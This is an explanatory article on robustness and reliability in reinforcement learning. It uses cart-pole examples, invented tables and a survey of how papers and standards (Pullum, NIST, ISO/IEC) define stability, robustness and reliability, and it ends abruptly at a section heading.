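# Robustness and reliability in reinforcement learning: consistent performance across similar environments and across repeated runs

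## What can vary when a reinforcement learning algorithm is tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, usually called the agent, observes a situation, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and then faces a new situation. A learning algorithm uses this experience to change how the agent chooses actions so that the agent collects more reward over time. Researchers have applied the method to backgammon, Go, robot control and self-driving cars.

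A good result in reinforcement learning may fail to recur for two reasons. The system that the agent acts in may change slightly after training, for example because a robot's joints wear or its floor gets wet. The result may also have been luck, in which case a second attempt under identical conditions would end differently. Robustness concerns the first problem and reliability concerns the second. Authors disagree about how to use both words, but the problems are distinct, and a very simple task is enough to show the difference.

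### Balancing a pole on a cart

*Cart Pole*, a page in the documentation of Gymnasium, a software library of test problems, describes a task in which an agent has to keep a pole upright on a cart. A hinge joins the pole to the cart, which runs along a frictionless track, and the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. At every step the agent receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each step earns a reward of 1. The attempt ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

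These rules and the physics of the cart and pole make up the environment, which consists of the possible states, the available actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. A policy, usually a neural network, is the rule the agent uses to pick its action. In cart-pole, it turns the four numbers into a push to the left or right. A rollout is one attempt at the task by a policy that is no longer learning, and the return is the total reward the policy collects in that attempt. Since every step earns 1, the return in cart-pole is the number of steps, and 500 is a perfect score.

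Many researchers discount later rewards, which changes the scale. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, write the return as a sum in which each later reward counts for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The maximum possible score depends on the task's step limit and on whether rewards are discounted. In CartPole, which gives a reward of 1 per step, a perfect policy scores 500 in the version that stops at 500 steps and 200 in an older version that stops at 200. With a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) of 0.99, a perfect 500-step attempt scores (1 − 0.99^500) / (1 − 0.99), or about 99.34. It is therefore useful to check the maximum before comparing figures from different papers.

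A training run is one complete execution of a learning algorithm, and it produces one policy. The run involves many random choices, beginning with the initial weights of the neural network. A computer generates these choices from a starting number called the seed. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* explains that the environment can also take a seed. Changing the seed changes the random choices and usually results in a different policy.

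Patterson and colleagues compare an individual learner to a rat in a maze and the algorithm to the rat's subspecies. In both cases, the experimenter observes individuals to learn about the group they belong to. Patterson and colleagues consider an algorithm fully specified only once its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) have values, because different values would produce different individuals. Below, "algorithm" includes these settings, so that the effect of changing them is not mistaken for the effect of an unlucky random seed.

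### Four sources of variation

A paper's single score for an algorithm on cart-pole depends on when in the training run the researcher measured it, the random seed, the rollouts averaged, and the particular cart-pole environment used.

A test's result depends on when in training the policy is measured, because an update can make a policy worse. Smooth progress within a single run is called training stability. In *Reliable Policy Iteration*, Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) ran several algorithms on cart-pole, including DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate the return from each action and then takes the action with the highest estimate. With a very small network, two layers of eight neurons, DQN learned for a while and then lost more than half of its peak performance. Stopping at the peak would have produced a much better result than running to the end.

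According to Patterson and colleagues, seeds matter because networks start with different weights and agents then see different data. The differences grow during training, because an agent that happens to push left early on reaches different states, learns from them, and then pushes differently again. Eshwar and colleagues trained every algorithm with ten seeds and averaged each run's return over the last tenth of training, which smooths out much of the variation within the run. In the same environment, the effect of the seed ranged from large to almost none, depending on the algorithm and network size. On the scale where 99.34 is perfect, DQN with the small network averaged 42.4, with a standard deviation of 27.1 across seeds. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how much each update changes its policy, averaged 89.8 with an equally small network and a standard deviation of 12.3.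 With layers of 64 neurons, PPO averaged 99.3 with a standard deviation of 0.0.

Even after training ends, a policy does not always get the same return. Each cart-pole attempt starts with the four numbers that describe its state drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05, and some policies also choose their actions partly at random. The same policy may hold the pole up for 500 steps from one starting state and drop it from another. Averaging over more rollouts gives a better estimate of a policy's average return, and Eshwar and colleagues used 100 rollouts at each measurement. However, more rollouts of one policy don't show how much results vary between policies trained with different seeds.

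A tester can also change the environment itself by altering the pole length, cart mass, gravity or force of the push, which are constants in the standard task. None of these is among the four numbers that the agent receives, so with a longer pole the policy gets the same kind of input as before, and only the way the pole moves is different.

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measure variation across time within a run, across runs, and across rollouts of a fixed policy. For each, they calculate the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the results) and the conditional value at risk (the average of the worst results). They do not measure variation across environments, which suggests a convenient distinction between reliability, as consistency within the same environment, and robustness, as consistency across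 similar environments.

### What robustness and reliability mean

An algorithm or policy is robust if its performance changes little when the environment changes slightly. It is reliable if its performance varies little across repeated training or testing runs in the same environment.

The definition of robustness is close to that in *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023), which says that robust systems generally limit changes in performance when the environment or the task changes. A policy may have to push quite differently to keep a longer pole upright, so *Algorithmic Robustness* includes systems that respond to a change or learn from it, as well as those that behave exactly as before.

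Neither definition requires good performance. A policy that lets every pole fall within a few steps, regardless of the pole's length or starting position, is very robust and very reliable, but useless. A robustness or reliability figure therefore means little without the average return.

Researchers also need to quantify what counts as a "slightly" different environment. They usually name a nominal environment, which is the unchanged one, and an uncertainty set, which is the collection of similar environments over which they claim robustness. They draw the boundary in different places even for cart-pole. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) uses training poles between 0.35 and 0.75 metres long and treats poles of 0.06 to 0.12 metres and 0.92 to 1.32 metres as outside the training distribution. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses training lengths from 0.25 to 0.75 and also varies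 the pole's mass. A pole of length 0.3 is within the training range only in the second paper, so a claim that a policy "is robust to pole length" is incomplete without a range.

### Testing a policy and testing an algorithm

One can use a longer pole to test the robustness of either a policy or the algorithm that learns it. To test the policy, one trains it on the normal pole, stops the learning, and sees how it does on the longer pole. To test the algorithm, one runs it again from scratch on the longer pole and sees whether it still finds a good policy.

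To distinguish the cases, let J(s, d, e) be the expected return of a policy trained with seed s in environment d and tested in environment e.

- Reliability across training runs: J changes little when s changes and d and e stay the same.
- Robustness of a policy: J changes little when e changes and s and d stay the same.
- Robustness of an algorithm: J, averaged over seeds, changes little when d and e change together.

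J is the average return over rollouts, so it does not measure how much the return varies between them. A policy is reliable across rollouts if its individual returns in one environment are close to J.

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, trained policies only on the normal cart-pole, then tested them with the pole's length multiplied by factors from 0.25 to 2. Their method, RFL-TV, aims for the highest return under the worst environment in an uncertainty set, and its policies scored near the maximum of 500 at every length. The best of the ordinary methods they compared scored between about 330 and 480, depending on the length.

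The size of that gap is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues tried three values of one setting and reported the best for each kind of change, which biases the comparison somewhat in their method's favour. They used three seeds with 20 test episodes each, and computed confidence intervals across seeds and episodes together. This mixes two of the sources of variation above, because only three policies produced all 60 episodes. The ordinary methods also did not do badly. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) cites earlier work in which standard algorithms coped well with changes to cart-pole, so success on cart-pole is weak evidence about harder tasks.

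Training can use more than one environment. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* draws a pole mass and length at random from the training range for every training sample, then runs 1,000 test rollouts per policy on variants inside and outside that range. This is still a test of policies, since learning has stopped by then. Only the variants outside the range test policies on poles unlike those in training. The method that did best on every variant gained most on these unfamiliar cases, including a heavier pole, a shorter pole and stronger gravity.

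Eshwar and colleagues tested algorithms by training them afresh in six variants of the environment, with ten seeds in each. Each variant halved or doubled one of three quantities: gravity, the mass of the cart or the mass of the pole. They kept every algorithm's settings at the values that suited the normal task. All the algorithms performed fairly steadily across the variants, and the proposed method kept its lead over DQN and matched PPO. The experiment doesn't show whether a policy trained under normal gravity would still work under double gravity, because each policy was tested only in the environment where it was trained.

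Which test matters depends on whether retraining is possible. An engineer who can train a new controller for each new machine mostly needs a robust algorithm. If the controller has to keep working as the machine wears out, the trained policy must be robust.

### Two invented algorithms

An example with made-up numbers shows why reliability and robustness need to be measured separately. Algorithms A and B each train three policies on a pole of normal length, using a different seed for each. Each policy is then tested on the normal pole, a longer one and a shorter one. Each score is a policy's average return at the end of training, over enough rollouts that the luck of the starting position no longer matters. An algorithm's scores therefore vary only with the seed and the environment. "Spread" is the highest score minus the lowest.

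| | Normal pole | Longer pole | Shorter pole | Spread across poles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, seed 1 | 100 | 60 | 62 | 40 |
| A, seed 2 | 99 | 61 | 61 | 38 |
| A, seed 3 | 101 | 59 | 63 | 42 |
| A, spread across seeds | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| B, seed 1 | 95 | 94 | 96 | 2 |
| B, seed 2 | 50 | 51 | 49 | 2 |
| B, seed 3 | 80 | 81 | 79 | 2 |
| B, spread across seeds | 45 | 43 | 47 | |

Differences down a column show reliability. On any given pole, the three policies from A differ by 2 points, and those from B by 43 to 47. Differences along a row show robustness. A policy from A loses around 40 points when the pole changes, while a policy from B gains or loses 2. Neither property implies the other, since algorithm A is reliable but its policies are not robust, and the opposite is true of algorithm B.

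A and B call for different precautions, even though their averages over all nine scores are nearly the same (74 for A and 75 for B). A paper that reported only these averages would hide how the algorithms differ. A user of B can train several policies, test them on the normal pole and keep the one that scores 95, which will do about as well on the other poles. This would barely help a user of A, because every policy from A fails on the longer pole in the same way.

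A careless experiment can also mistake one problem for the other. Suppose a tester tries B's first policy on the normal pole and B's second policy on the longer pole. The scores are 95 and 51, which looks like a serious lack of robustness, though the pole had almost nothing to do with it. Tests of algorithms run this risk all the time, since every variant gets newly trained policies. That is why they need several seeds per variant. (The table itself is silent on the robustness of A and B as algorithms, because nobody retrained them on the other poles.)

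*Learning a subspace of policies for online adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Gaya, Soulier and Denoyer, 2021) reports a real test much like the invented one, using a standard algorithm called A2C and episodes of 200 steps. On a pole twice the normal length, the policies averaged 54.4, with a standard deviation of 81.6. On a pole a tenth of the normal length, they averaged 67.0, with a standard deviation of 33.1. Making the pole ten times its normal mass made no difference, and the policies still averaged 200.0, with a standard deviation of 0.0.

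The standard deviation of 81.6 is close to the largest possible. When scores must lie between 0 and 200 and their average is 54.4, the standard deviation cannot exceed about 89, and it gets near that only if most scores are very low and a few are close to 200. In their tables for other tasks, Gaya and colleagues give spreads over ten training seeds. If the cart-pole figures are of the same kind, a few of the policies kept the long pole balanced for nearly the whole episode and most dropped it early. On the heavy pole, the same policies all reached the 200-step limit. The spread across seeds therefore depends on the pole, unlike in the invented table, where it is much the same on every pole. An algorithm that looks perfectly reliable in one environment may give very different results from seed to seed in another.

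## How published work uses "stability", "robustness" and "reliability"

Researchers test both changed environments and repeated training, but the words they use don't reliably show which they tested. The broadest evidence comes from a literature review, *Review of Metrics to Measure the Stability, Robustness and Resilience*, in which Pullum (2022) looked for papers that measured any of these three qualities in reinforcement learning. She included stability because authors had used the word interchangeably with robustness, and resilience because some had used it for a state beyond robustness.

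### A review of 248 papers

Pullum searched two subscription databases and a preprint archive. Each search combined "reinforcement learning" with a word for the quality (stability, or any word beginning with "robust" or "resilien") and a word for measurement, such as "metric" or "score". The searches, finished by 31 October 2020, returned 16,015 items. She cut these to 699 by removing irrelevant items, to 580 by removing duplicates, and to 546 by removing conference volumes whose relevant papers she already had. She then dropped papers that were off topic or had neither a metric nor any theory, which left 248 papers, published between 2002 and 2020.

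Of these, 76 were on stability, 169 on robustness and 3 on resilience. Stability is also mentioned in 104 of the robustness papers, and robustness in 50 of the stability papers. Pullum lists nine papers, all from the robustness group, that used one word for another, and she found several more that did the same. Mentioning both words doesn't prove that a paper confuses them, since an author has to mention both to distinguish them.

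Pullum sorted the papers she counted by the search that found them, and she did not search for "reliability". Her review is good evidence of how authors used "stability" and "robustness" up to 2020, but it cannot show how often they wrote "reliability" or what they meant by it.

Pullum also recorded what each paper's system was meant to withstand. Among papers with a numerical measure, 41 dealt with changes in the operating environment, 35 with noise and other disturbances, and 19 with differences between the training environment and the one where the system was tested or used. Only 5 dealt with differences in the training data or in the starting point of training, the category nearest to reliability across training runs. The terms overlapped in use, since 4 of those 5 papers came from the robustness group and 8 stability papers dealt with changes in the operating environment, which is a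 matter of robustness.

Another 35 papers did not state what their system was supposed to withstand. Of these, 21 were stability papers, half of all the stability papers with a numerical measure. A reader cannot check a claim that an algorithm is "stable" without knowing what the authors varied.

Pullum distinguishes internal measures, taken during training (such as the average reward over time), from external measures of how well the resulting system performs. About 40% of the robustness papers used an internal measure. A curve of rewards during training can be part of a robustness test if the training environment varies. Otherwise it shows training stability, or reliability if the paper plots several runs.

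In control engineering, "stability" also means that a system stays near a resting point, or returns to it, after a push. Fifty of the papers (35 in the stability group and 15 in the robustness group) used Lyapunov theory, a method for proving this. The engineer looks for a quantity, similar to energy, that keeps falling while the system is away from the resting point. For cart-pole, such a proof might show that the pole comes back upright after a small nudge. It wouldn't show that a second training run would produce an equally good controller or, unless it covered other pole lengths, that the same controller could balance a longer pole.

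### Pullum's own definitions

Pullum found little agreement in the literature, so she chose definitions for her review. She calls a learning algorithm stable if a small change in the training set results in a similar model. She treats robustness as a property of the model, and takes the idea from computer software, where a robust program performs well even under unusual conditions that strain its designers' assumptions. She suggests measuring both with the loss, a score for errors in which lower is better. Stability is the variance of the loss over all datasets, and robustness is the loss itself over all datasets.

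Pullum's distinction between algorithm and model resembles the one between testing an algorithm and testing a policy. The rest of her scheme is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, where agents usually collect their own training data, because those data change both when the seed changes and when the pole gets longer. Stability in her sense therefore covers both reliability across training runs and the robustness of an algorithm. It is also stricter than either, because it requires a similar model and not just similar performance, and two policies can balance a pole equally well with quite different pushes.

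How the invented algorithms A and B compare depends heavily on what "datasets" means. A's first policy scored 100, 60 and 62 on the three poles, and B's second policy scored 50, 51 and 49. If each pole counts as a dataset, and returns replace losses so that higher is better, A's policy is more robust by Pullum's measure because its average is higher (74 against 50), even though its score drops by about 40 points when the pole changes. B's policy counts as more stable because its variance is much lower.

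If each seed's training data count as a dataset and we compare only the scores on the normal pole, A is more stable than B. A's policies scored 100, 99 and 101, while B's scored 95, 50 and 80. B was more stable in the earlier comparison, which used scores from the same table.

Pullum's measure of robustness, an average over many conditions, also differs from robustness as a small change in performance. The average is useful to someone who wants a high overall score, but it doesn't show how much performance varies between conditions, because a policy's excellent result on the normal pole can offset a bad result elsewhere.

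### "Robustness" for repeated runs and "stability" for new environments

More recent work still uses these terms inconsistently. In *A critical assessment of reinforcement learning methods for microswimmer navigation*, Mecanna, Loisy and Eloy (2025) use "robustness" to mean how repeatable training is, which is reliability across training runs. They trained simulated swimmers to travel as far upwards as possible in a moving fluid. They compared tabular Q-learning, A2C and PPO, running each with ten seeds in each of three kinds of flow.

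Q-learning was the least repeatable. In two of the three flows a single run beat all the others, and performance often dropped suddenly within a run, so training was also unstable. A2C was repeatable in turbulence but less so in the other flows, and in one run its agent learned nothing. PPO reached the same performance with very little variation between runs.

For each algorithm and flow, Mecanna and colleagues evaluated only the best policy from any point in training. In one of the two flows where a single run stood out, the best Q-learning policy travelled 1.9 times as far as a swimmer that always heads straight up, and the best PPO policy travelled 2.35 times as far as that swimmer. These scores don't show that Q-learning's result depended on a lucky seed while PPO's did not.

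Mecanna and colleagues also ran something closer to a robustness test, though they didn't call it that. In turbulence, they trained policies on 80% of the simulated time and tested them on the remaining 20%. This was a mild test because the unseen flow came from the same simulation. The term "interventional robustness", a measure discussed later, also refers to what repeated training produces.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, use "stability" largely to mean performance in different environments. They offer guidelines for designing algorithms that send people messages, for example in health studies. In Oralytics, the study they use as their case, an algorithm decides twice a day whether to send a user a message that encourages tooth-brushing. The reward is the number of seconds the user then spends brushing. Changing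 the algorithm after a registered trial begins would endanger the trial's validity, so the investigators need to find the algorithm's weaknesses beforehand in simulation.

In their guidelines, Trella and colleagues use "stability" for two requirements. The algorithm must run without constant monitoring, and it must perform well across a variety of plausible environments. They recommend building a simulator that imitates the existing data as closely as possible and then making altered versions of it. In one version, users might respond differently to the same message. In another, their responses might change as the study goes on, or the effect of a message might be so small that random noise nearly hides it.

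The tooth-brushing algorithm keeps learning during the study, so each altered simulator is both a new training environment and a new test. This tests the algorithm's robustness, much like Eshwar and colleagues' retraining of cart-pole algorithms under altered gravity. Trella and colleagues also include documentation and reproducibility of results in their general description of stability. In this framework, a report that an algorithm is "stable" could mean that it runs unattended, that it handles different users, or that others can reproduce its results.

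### Keeping the same output or the same performance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) use "stability" more narrowly. In their joint standard 24029-2, on proving that neural networks are robust, ISO/IEC (2023) define stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. It is one of four properties that they use to assess robustness. The others are sensitivity (how much the output varies when the inputs change), relevance (how much each input matters compared with the rest) and reachability (whether an agent can get into a given set of states). ISO/IEC use "stability" to describe a trained network, whereas Pullum uses it to describe the learning algorithm.

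*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) applies the standard to agents that advise power grid operators on how to relieve overloaded lines. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under perturbations, whether natural errors or deliberate attacks, and resilience as the ability to prepare for such disturbances, adapt to them and recover quickly. In the paper's tests, the perturbations alter the measurements the agent receives but not the actual state of the grid. The equivalent in cart-pole would be a pole of normal length with a faulty reading of its angle.

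Their most direct robustness metric is the difference in total reward. If Rᵘₖ is the reward at step k with correct measurements, and Rᵖₖ is the reward at the same step with faulty ones, the loss of performance over a whole attempt is:

Σₖ Rᵘₖ − Σₖ Rᵖₖ

To measure stability, Tjhay and colleagues compare actions instead of rewards. They count the steps at which the faulty measurements lead the agent to choose a different action. Because this count gives every difference equal weight, they also calculate how similar the two actions are. The similarity score averages two parts, one for the changes that both actions make to the grid and one for the substations that both affect.

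Suppose one action reconnects lines 1 and 2 at a substation, and another reconnects lines 1 and 3 there, with line 1 going to the same place in both. The actions share half of their changes and affect the same substation, so their similarity is (0.5 + 1) / 2, or 0.75.

The reward and action metrics can give different results. If an agent switches to an equally good action, its stability score falls but its performance score does not. Requiring the agent to keep the same action is still reasonable when only a measurement is wrong, because the best action for the real grid has not changed. It is less reasonable when the environment itself changes, since a longer pole may require different pushes.

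*Algorithmic Robustness* sorts robust systems by how they maintain performance when conditions change. An invariant system does not react to the change. A responsive system reacts but does not learn from it, like a self-driving car that slows down whenever snow covers the road. An adaptive system does learn from the change, so a car might learn how dust affects its braking and handle the next dusty road better.

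Other things being equal, an invariant system is preferable because it needs no time to adjust, but responsive and adaptive systems should cope with a wider range of changes. The stability metrics for the power grid give better scores to invariant systems, while the tooth-brushing algorithm is designed to adapt. Both kinds of system can count as robust, but a metric that suits one would be misleading for the other.

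*Algorithmic Robustness* also warns that a fall in performance isn't always a weakness, because some changes make a task harder even for a perfect system. If a policy's score drops from 100 to 60 with a longer pole, that is a serious weakness if another policy could still score 100 there, but not if 60 is the best possible score. The paper therefore treats robustness as a matter of degree and compares systems with one another.

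Authors also disagree about whether robustness covers deliberate attacks. *Algorithmic Robustness* leaves them to the study of security and resilience, while Tjhay and colleagues include them. In Pullum's review, 56 of the 169 robustness papers mention the word "adversarial". Two researchers may therefore both define robustness as steady performance but test it against very different things, such as ordinary wear on a machine and an attacker looking for its weakest point.

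### Robust reinforcement learning as a research field

Researchers who work on "robust reinforcement learning" under that name use the term more consistently. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, collected definitions and found certain uses relatively consistent. They trace the term to Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya, who meant reinforcement learning that explicitly accounts for disturbed inputs and errors in the model of the environment. At about the same time, G. Iyengar proposed a robust form of dynamic programming, a method that calculates the best policy from a known model, to make that policy less sensitive to ambiguity in the transition probabilities.

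Two later surveys that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez quote also define robustness in terms of uncertainty about the environment. One gives varying physical parameters as an example, which would include the length of a pole. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez extend the definition to uncertainty in all the information the agent receives. Under their definition, robust reinforcement learning includes methods for coping with a faulty angle reading as well as methods for coping with a longer pole.

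This consistency is compatible with Pullum's finding of little agreement, because her search could pick up any reinforcement learning paper with a word beginning with "robust" and a word for measurement. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez looked at definitions of a recognised research topic, whose methods often aim for the best worst-case return. Outside that topic, "robust" is also an ordinary adjective. For example, Mecanna and colleagues write that PPO "robustly reaches the same performance", which most readers would understand without thinking of uncertain transition probabilities.

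Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez call "safe reinforcement learning" a heavily overloaded term and find four meanings for it in the literature: consistent performance, staying within safety constraints, having the right objective, and accepting human intervention. They explain consistent performance as always performing well in various conditions, which they note is similar to robust reinforcement learning, although the phrase itself sounds like reliability. Their own definition of safe reinforcement learning includes all four meanings, and they use the term to cover robustness as well.

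### Official definitions

NIST, the United States government's standards institute, distinguishes reliability from robustness in its AI Risk Management Framework. The chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes both definitions from the ISO/IEC specification TS 5723. Reliability is the ability of an item "to perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. A robust system keeps performing at the same level "under a variety of circumstances". NIST is revising the framework, so its wording may change.

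The difference between given conditions and a variety of circumstances is close to the difference between one environment and several similar ones. One difference between the official definition of reliability and reproducible performance is that the words "as required" set a minimum standard. A policy that drops every pole would fail that standard, even though its performance is reproducible.

The official definition also applies to an item that already exists. An engineer could meet it with B's first policy if its average of 95 was good enough and individual attempts did not fall below the requirement, even though B's other two training runs produced policies with averages of 50 and 80. Those other runs would matter a great deal to a researcher who wants to know whether the training method works.

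NIST also requires a robust system to minimise potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. A delivery robot that stops at a flooded corridor would collect less reward than usual and so look less robust when measured by return, but stopping might be what NIST wants.

SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, includes an older definition, from 2010, by ISO, IEC and the engineering association IEEE. It describes robustness as the degree to which a system "can function correctly" despite invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions. This covers both a false sensor reading and a change in the surroundings. A system whose score falls somewhat could still qualify if it keeps working correctly, so the definition is less strict than one based on unchanged performance.

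Some ISO and IEC documents treat reliability and robustness as separate properties, while others treat one as part of the other. TS 5723 (ISO/IEC, 2022), a vocabulary of trustworthiness, lists them as separate characteristics. It has two entries for reliability and one for robustness, and ISO/IEC explain that some characteristics have several definitions because different fields need them. Standard 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022), which sets out concepts and terms for artificial intelligence, also gives the two properties separate clauses.

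By contrast, the quality model in ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) treats robustness as a sub-characteristic of reliability, according to the introduction to ISO/IEC 24029-2. ISO/IEC TS 25058 (2024) also groups robustness under reliability, along with maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability.

Algorithm A is reliable if reliability means giving reproducible results, but not if reliability also includes robustness.

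The broader meaning has some merit, because people who depend on a machine want it to keep working and may not care whether an unlucky seed or a wet floor caused a failure. Someone who has to repair the machine does need to know the cause, because the remedy for B does little for A. Separate figures for the two properties are therefore more useful to an engineer than a single combined reliability score. Chan and colleagues separate the properties by measuring reliability only within a fixed environment.

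The table gives the nearest equivalent for each of the main uses.

| Source | Word | What should stay steady | What changes | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pullum | Stability | The model that training produces | Training data | Reliability across training runs, or robustness of an algorithm |
| Pullum | Robustness | A good level of performance | Datasets or operating conditions | Average performance across environments |
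| Mecanna and colleagues | Robustness | Results of training | Seed | Reliability across training runs |
| Trella and colleagues | Stability | Performance of an algorithm that keeps learning | Simulated users and conditions | Robustness of an algorithm |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Stability | Output of a trained network | Inputs | No exact equivalent, since performance may stay the same when the output changes |
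| Tjhay and colleagues | Robustness | Performance | Measurements, through error or attack | Robustness of a policy, with faulty inputs in place of a changed environment |
| Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez | Robustness | Performance | Anything uncertain in the environment or the agent's information | Robustness, including faulty inputs |
| *Algorithmic Robustness* | Robustness | Performance | Task or environment, without an attacker | Robustness |
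| NIST | Reliability | Performance that meets a requirement | Time, under given conditions | Reliability across rollouts, with a minimum standard |
| NIST | Robustness | Level of performance | Circumstances | Robustness, with a duty to limit harm |
| ISO/IEC TS 25058 | Reliability | Several qualities, including robustness | Depends on the quality | Reliability and robustness together |
| Chan and colleagues | Reliability | Performance in a fixed environment | Time within a run, training run or rollout | Training stability and reliability |

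## Reliability as low variability in training: the metrics of Chan and colleagues

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues showed that the same algorithm with the same hyperparameters could give clearly different learning curves (plots of performance over the course of training) under different random seeds. Performance also depended on the environment and on how the algorithm was coded. These results cast doubt on published comparisons, since a new algorithm might beat an old one only because it had luckier seeds.

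Researchers at the time usually described differences between runs with a standard deviation. That single number does not show whether an algorithm's runs end at different levels or its performance jumps up and down within every run, so Chan and colleagues proposed seven metrics instead.

### The seven metrics

For each of their three kinds of variation, Chan and colleagues use the interquartile range (IQR) to measure dispersion, or how spread out the results are, and the conditional value at risk (CVaR) to measure risk, or how bad the worst results are. They measure risk within a run twice, once for sudden drops and once for slow declines, which brings the total to seven metrics.

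| Where results vary | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Across time within a run | IQR of the changes from one evaluation to the next | CVaR of those changes (short-term); CVaR of the fall from the highest point so far (long-term) |
| Across training runs | IQR across runs, after smoothing each learning curve | CVaR of final performance |
| Across rollouts of one policy | IQR of returns | CVaR of returns |

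The first row measures training stability, and the other two measure reliability across training runs and across rollouts.

The IQR is the 75th percentile of the results minus the 25th. To calculate the CVaR, which comes from finance, one picks a fraction α, finds the value that separates the worst α of the results from the rest (the value at risk, or VaR), and averages everything at or below that value:

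CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

When X is a return, a higher CVaR is better. A made-up example shows how the two measures can disagree. Algorithms C and D each train five policies on the same task, with these final returns:

| | Algorithm C | Algorithm D |
|---|---|---|
| Final returns | 20, 95, 97, 98, 100 | 72, 77, 82, 87, 92 |
| Mean | 82 | 82 |
| Median | 97 | 82 |
| Standard deviation | 34.7 | 7.9 |
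| IQR | 3 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst fifth | 20 | 72 |

C looks more reliable by IQR, but D looks more reliable by CVaR and standard deviation. A user who can train several policies and keep the best would probably prefer C. A user who can train only one might prefer D because, if these five runs are typical, C has a one-in-five chance of producing a very bad policy.

Chan and colleagues prefer the IQR to the standard deviation because training results often form two clusters, one near the starting level and one near the level that successful runs reach. C's standard deviation of about 35 describes its runs poorly, because four of them lie within 5 points of each other and the fifth is 75 points below the nearest. However, failures may not affect the IQR at all when fewer than a quarter of the runs fail. If a second run of C had also failed, so that the returns were 20, 22, 97, 98 and 100, the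 IQR would have risen from 3 to 76.

CVaR covers those failures, but its value depends on the fraction α. C's worst fifth averages 20 and its worst two-fifths average 57.5, so a CVaR means little unless the researcher also reports α.

### Variation within a training run

A good learning curve rises, so returns vary within a run even when training goes well. Suppose one run scores 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 at six successive evaluations, and another scores 0, 40, 30, 70, 60 and 100. The IQR of the raw scores is 50 for the first run and 35 for the second, which makes the uneven run look steadier.

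Chan and colleagues avoid this by detrending, which means removing the general rise before measuring the variation. They replace each score with its change since the previous evaluation. The first run then becomes 20, 20, 20, 20 and 20, with an IQR of 0, and the second becomes 40, −10, 40, −10 and 40, with an IQR of 50. In practice they calculate the IQR in a window that slides along the curve.

Another way to detrend is to fit a trend line and subtract it, which works better if performance keeps returning to the line after a disturbance. Chan and colleagues argue that real learning curves behave more like a random walk, in which each disturbance has a lasting effect. They applied a statistical test for lasting effects to their Atari runs, and it ruled them out in 72% of the raw curves and 92% of the differenced ones. The increase shows that differencing helps, but the 72% weakens their argument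 because most of the curves did not look like random walks even before differencing. Differencing also has no setting to choose, so researchers cannot pick one that makes their algorithm look better.

Short-term risk is the CVaR of the same changes, or the average of the worst drops between evaluations. It can miss a slow decline. If a policy peaks at 100 and then loses 5 points at each of the next four evaluations, no single drop is larger than 5, but the run has lost 20 points. Long-term risk therefore uses the drawdown, the current score minus the highest score so far. Long-term risk is the only one of the seven metrics biased by how often the researcher evaluates the policy, because extra evaluations can reveal a higher peak, so comparisons need the same evaluation schedule for every algorithm.

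Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019), in *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*, applied these within-run metrics to TD3, an algorithm for tasks with continuous actions, such as robot control. On a simulated one-legged robot and a pole-balancing task, TD3's policy could go from near-optimal to extremely bad by the next evaluation. Each evaluation averaged 100 episodes, so unlucky episodes probably don't explain these collapses. Many papers plot a moving average, which hides them.

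TD3 keeps two copies of its policy. One copy changes at every update, and the other, called the target, follows it slowly and guides the learning. Tessler and colleagues changed the target only when a statistical test showed, with 80 to 90% confidence, that the new policy was better. Over five seeds per task, this method gave the lowest dispersion across time. Its worst short-term drops were also smaller than those of ordinary TD3, although a cruder rule that kept whichever policy had the highest measured average did about as well on that metric.

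Tessler and colleagues chose not to address differences between seeds. Training stability does not guarantee reliability across runs, since C's five runs could each have risen smoothly and still ended at 20, 95, 97, 98 and 100.

### Separating runs from rollouts

To measure dispersion across runs, Chan and colleagues first smooth each learning curve, so that a momentary dip in one run does not count as a difference between runs. They then calculate the interquartile range across runs at several points in training. They also allow hyperparameters to vary between runs, in which case the metric combines the effects of the hyperparameters and the seed.

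Chance variation in test scores can also be mistaken for variation between training runs. In *Let's Play Again* (2019), Clary, Foley and colleagues trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then tested every policy for 100 episodes. In one case, all ten policies had much the same wide distribution of scores. A tester who ran only a few episodes with each policy would have got different averages and might have attributed the differences to the seeds.

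On Q\*bert, the scores of individual A2C policies fell into two clusters, and the overall average of about 2,425 was one of the least common scores. On Space Invaders, the two clusters appeared only when Clary and colleagues combined the scores of all ten policies, which suggests differences between seeds. An average with an error bar would not distinguish these cases. Playing more games with an existing policy takes much less computation than training a new one, so there is little excuse for not separating the variation between policies from the variation within each policy's scores.

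### Comparing algorithms with different scores

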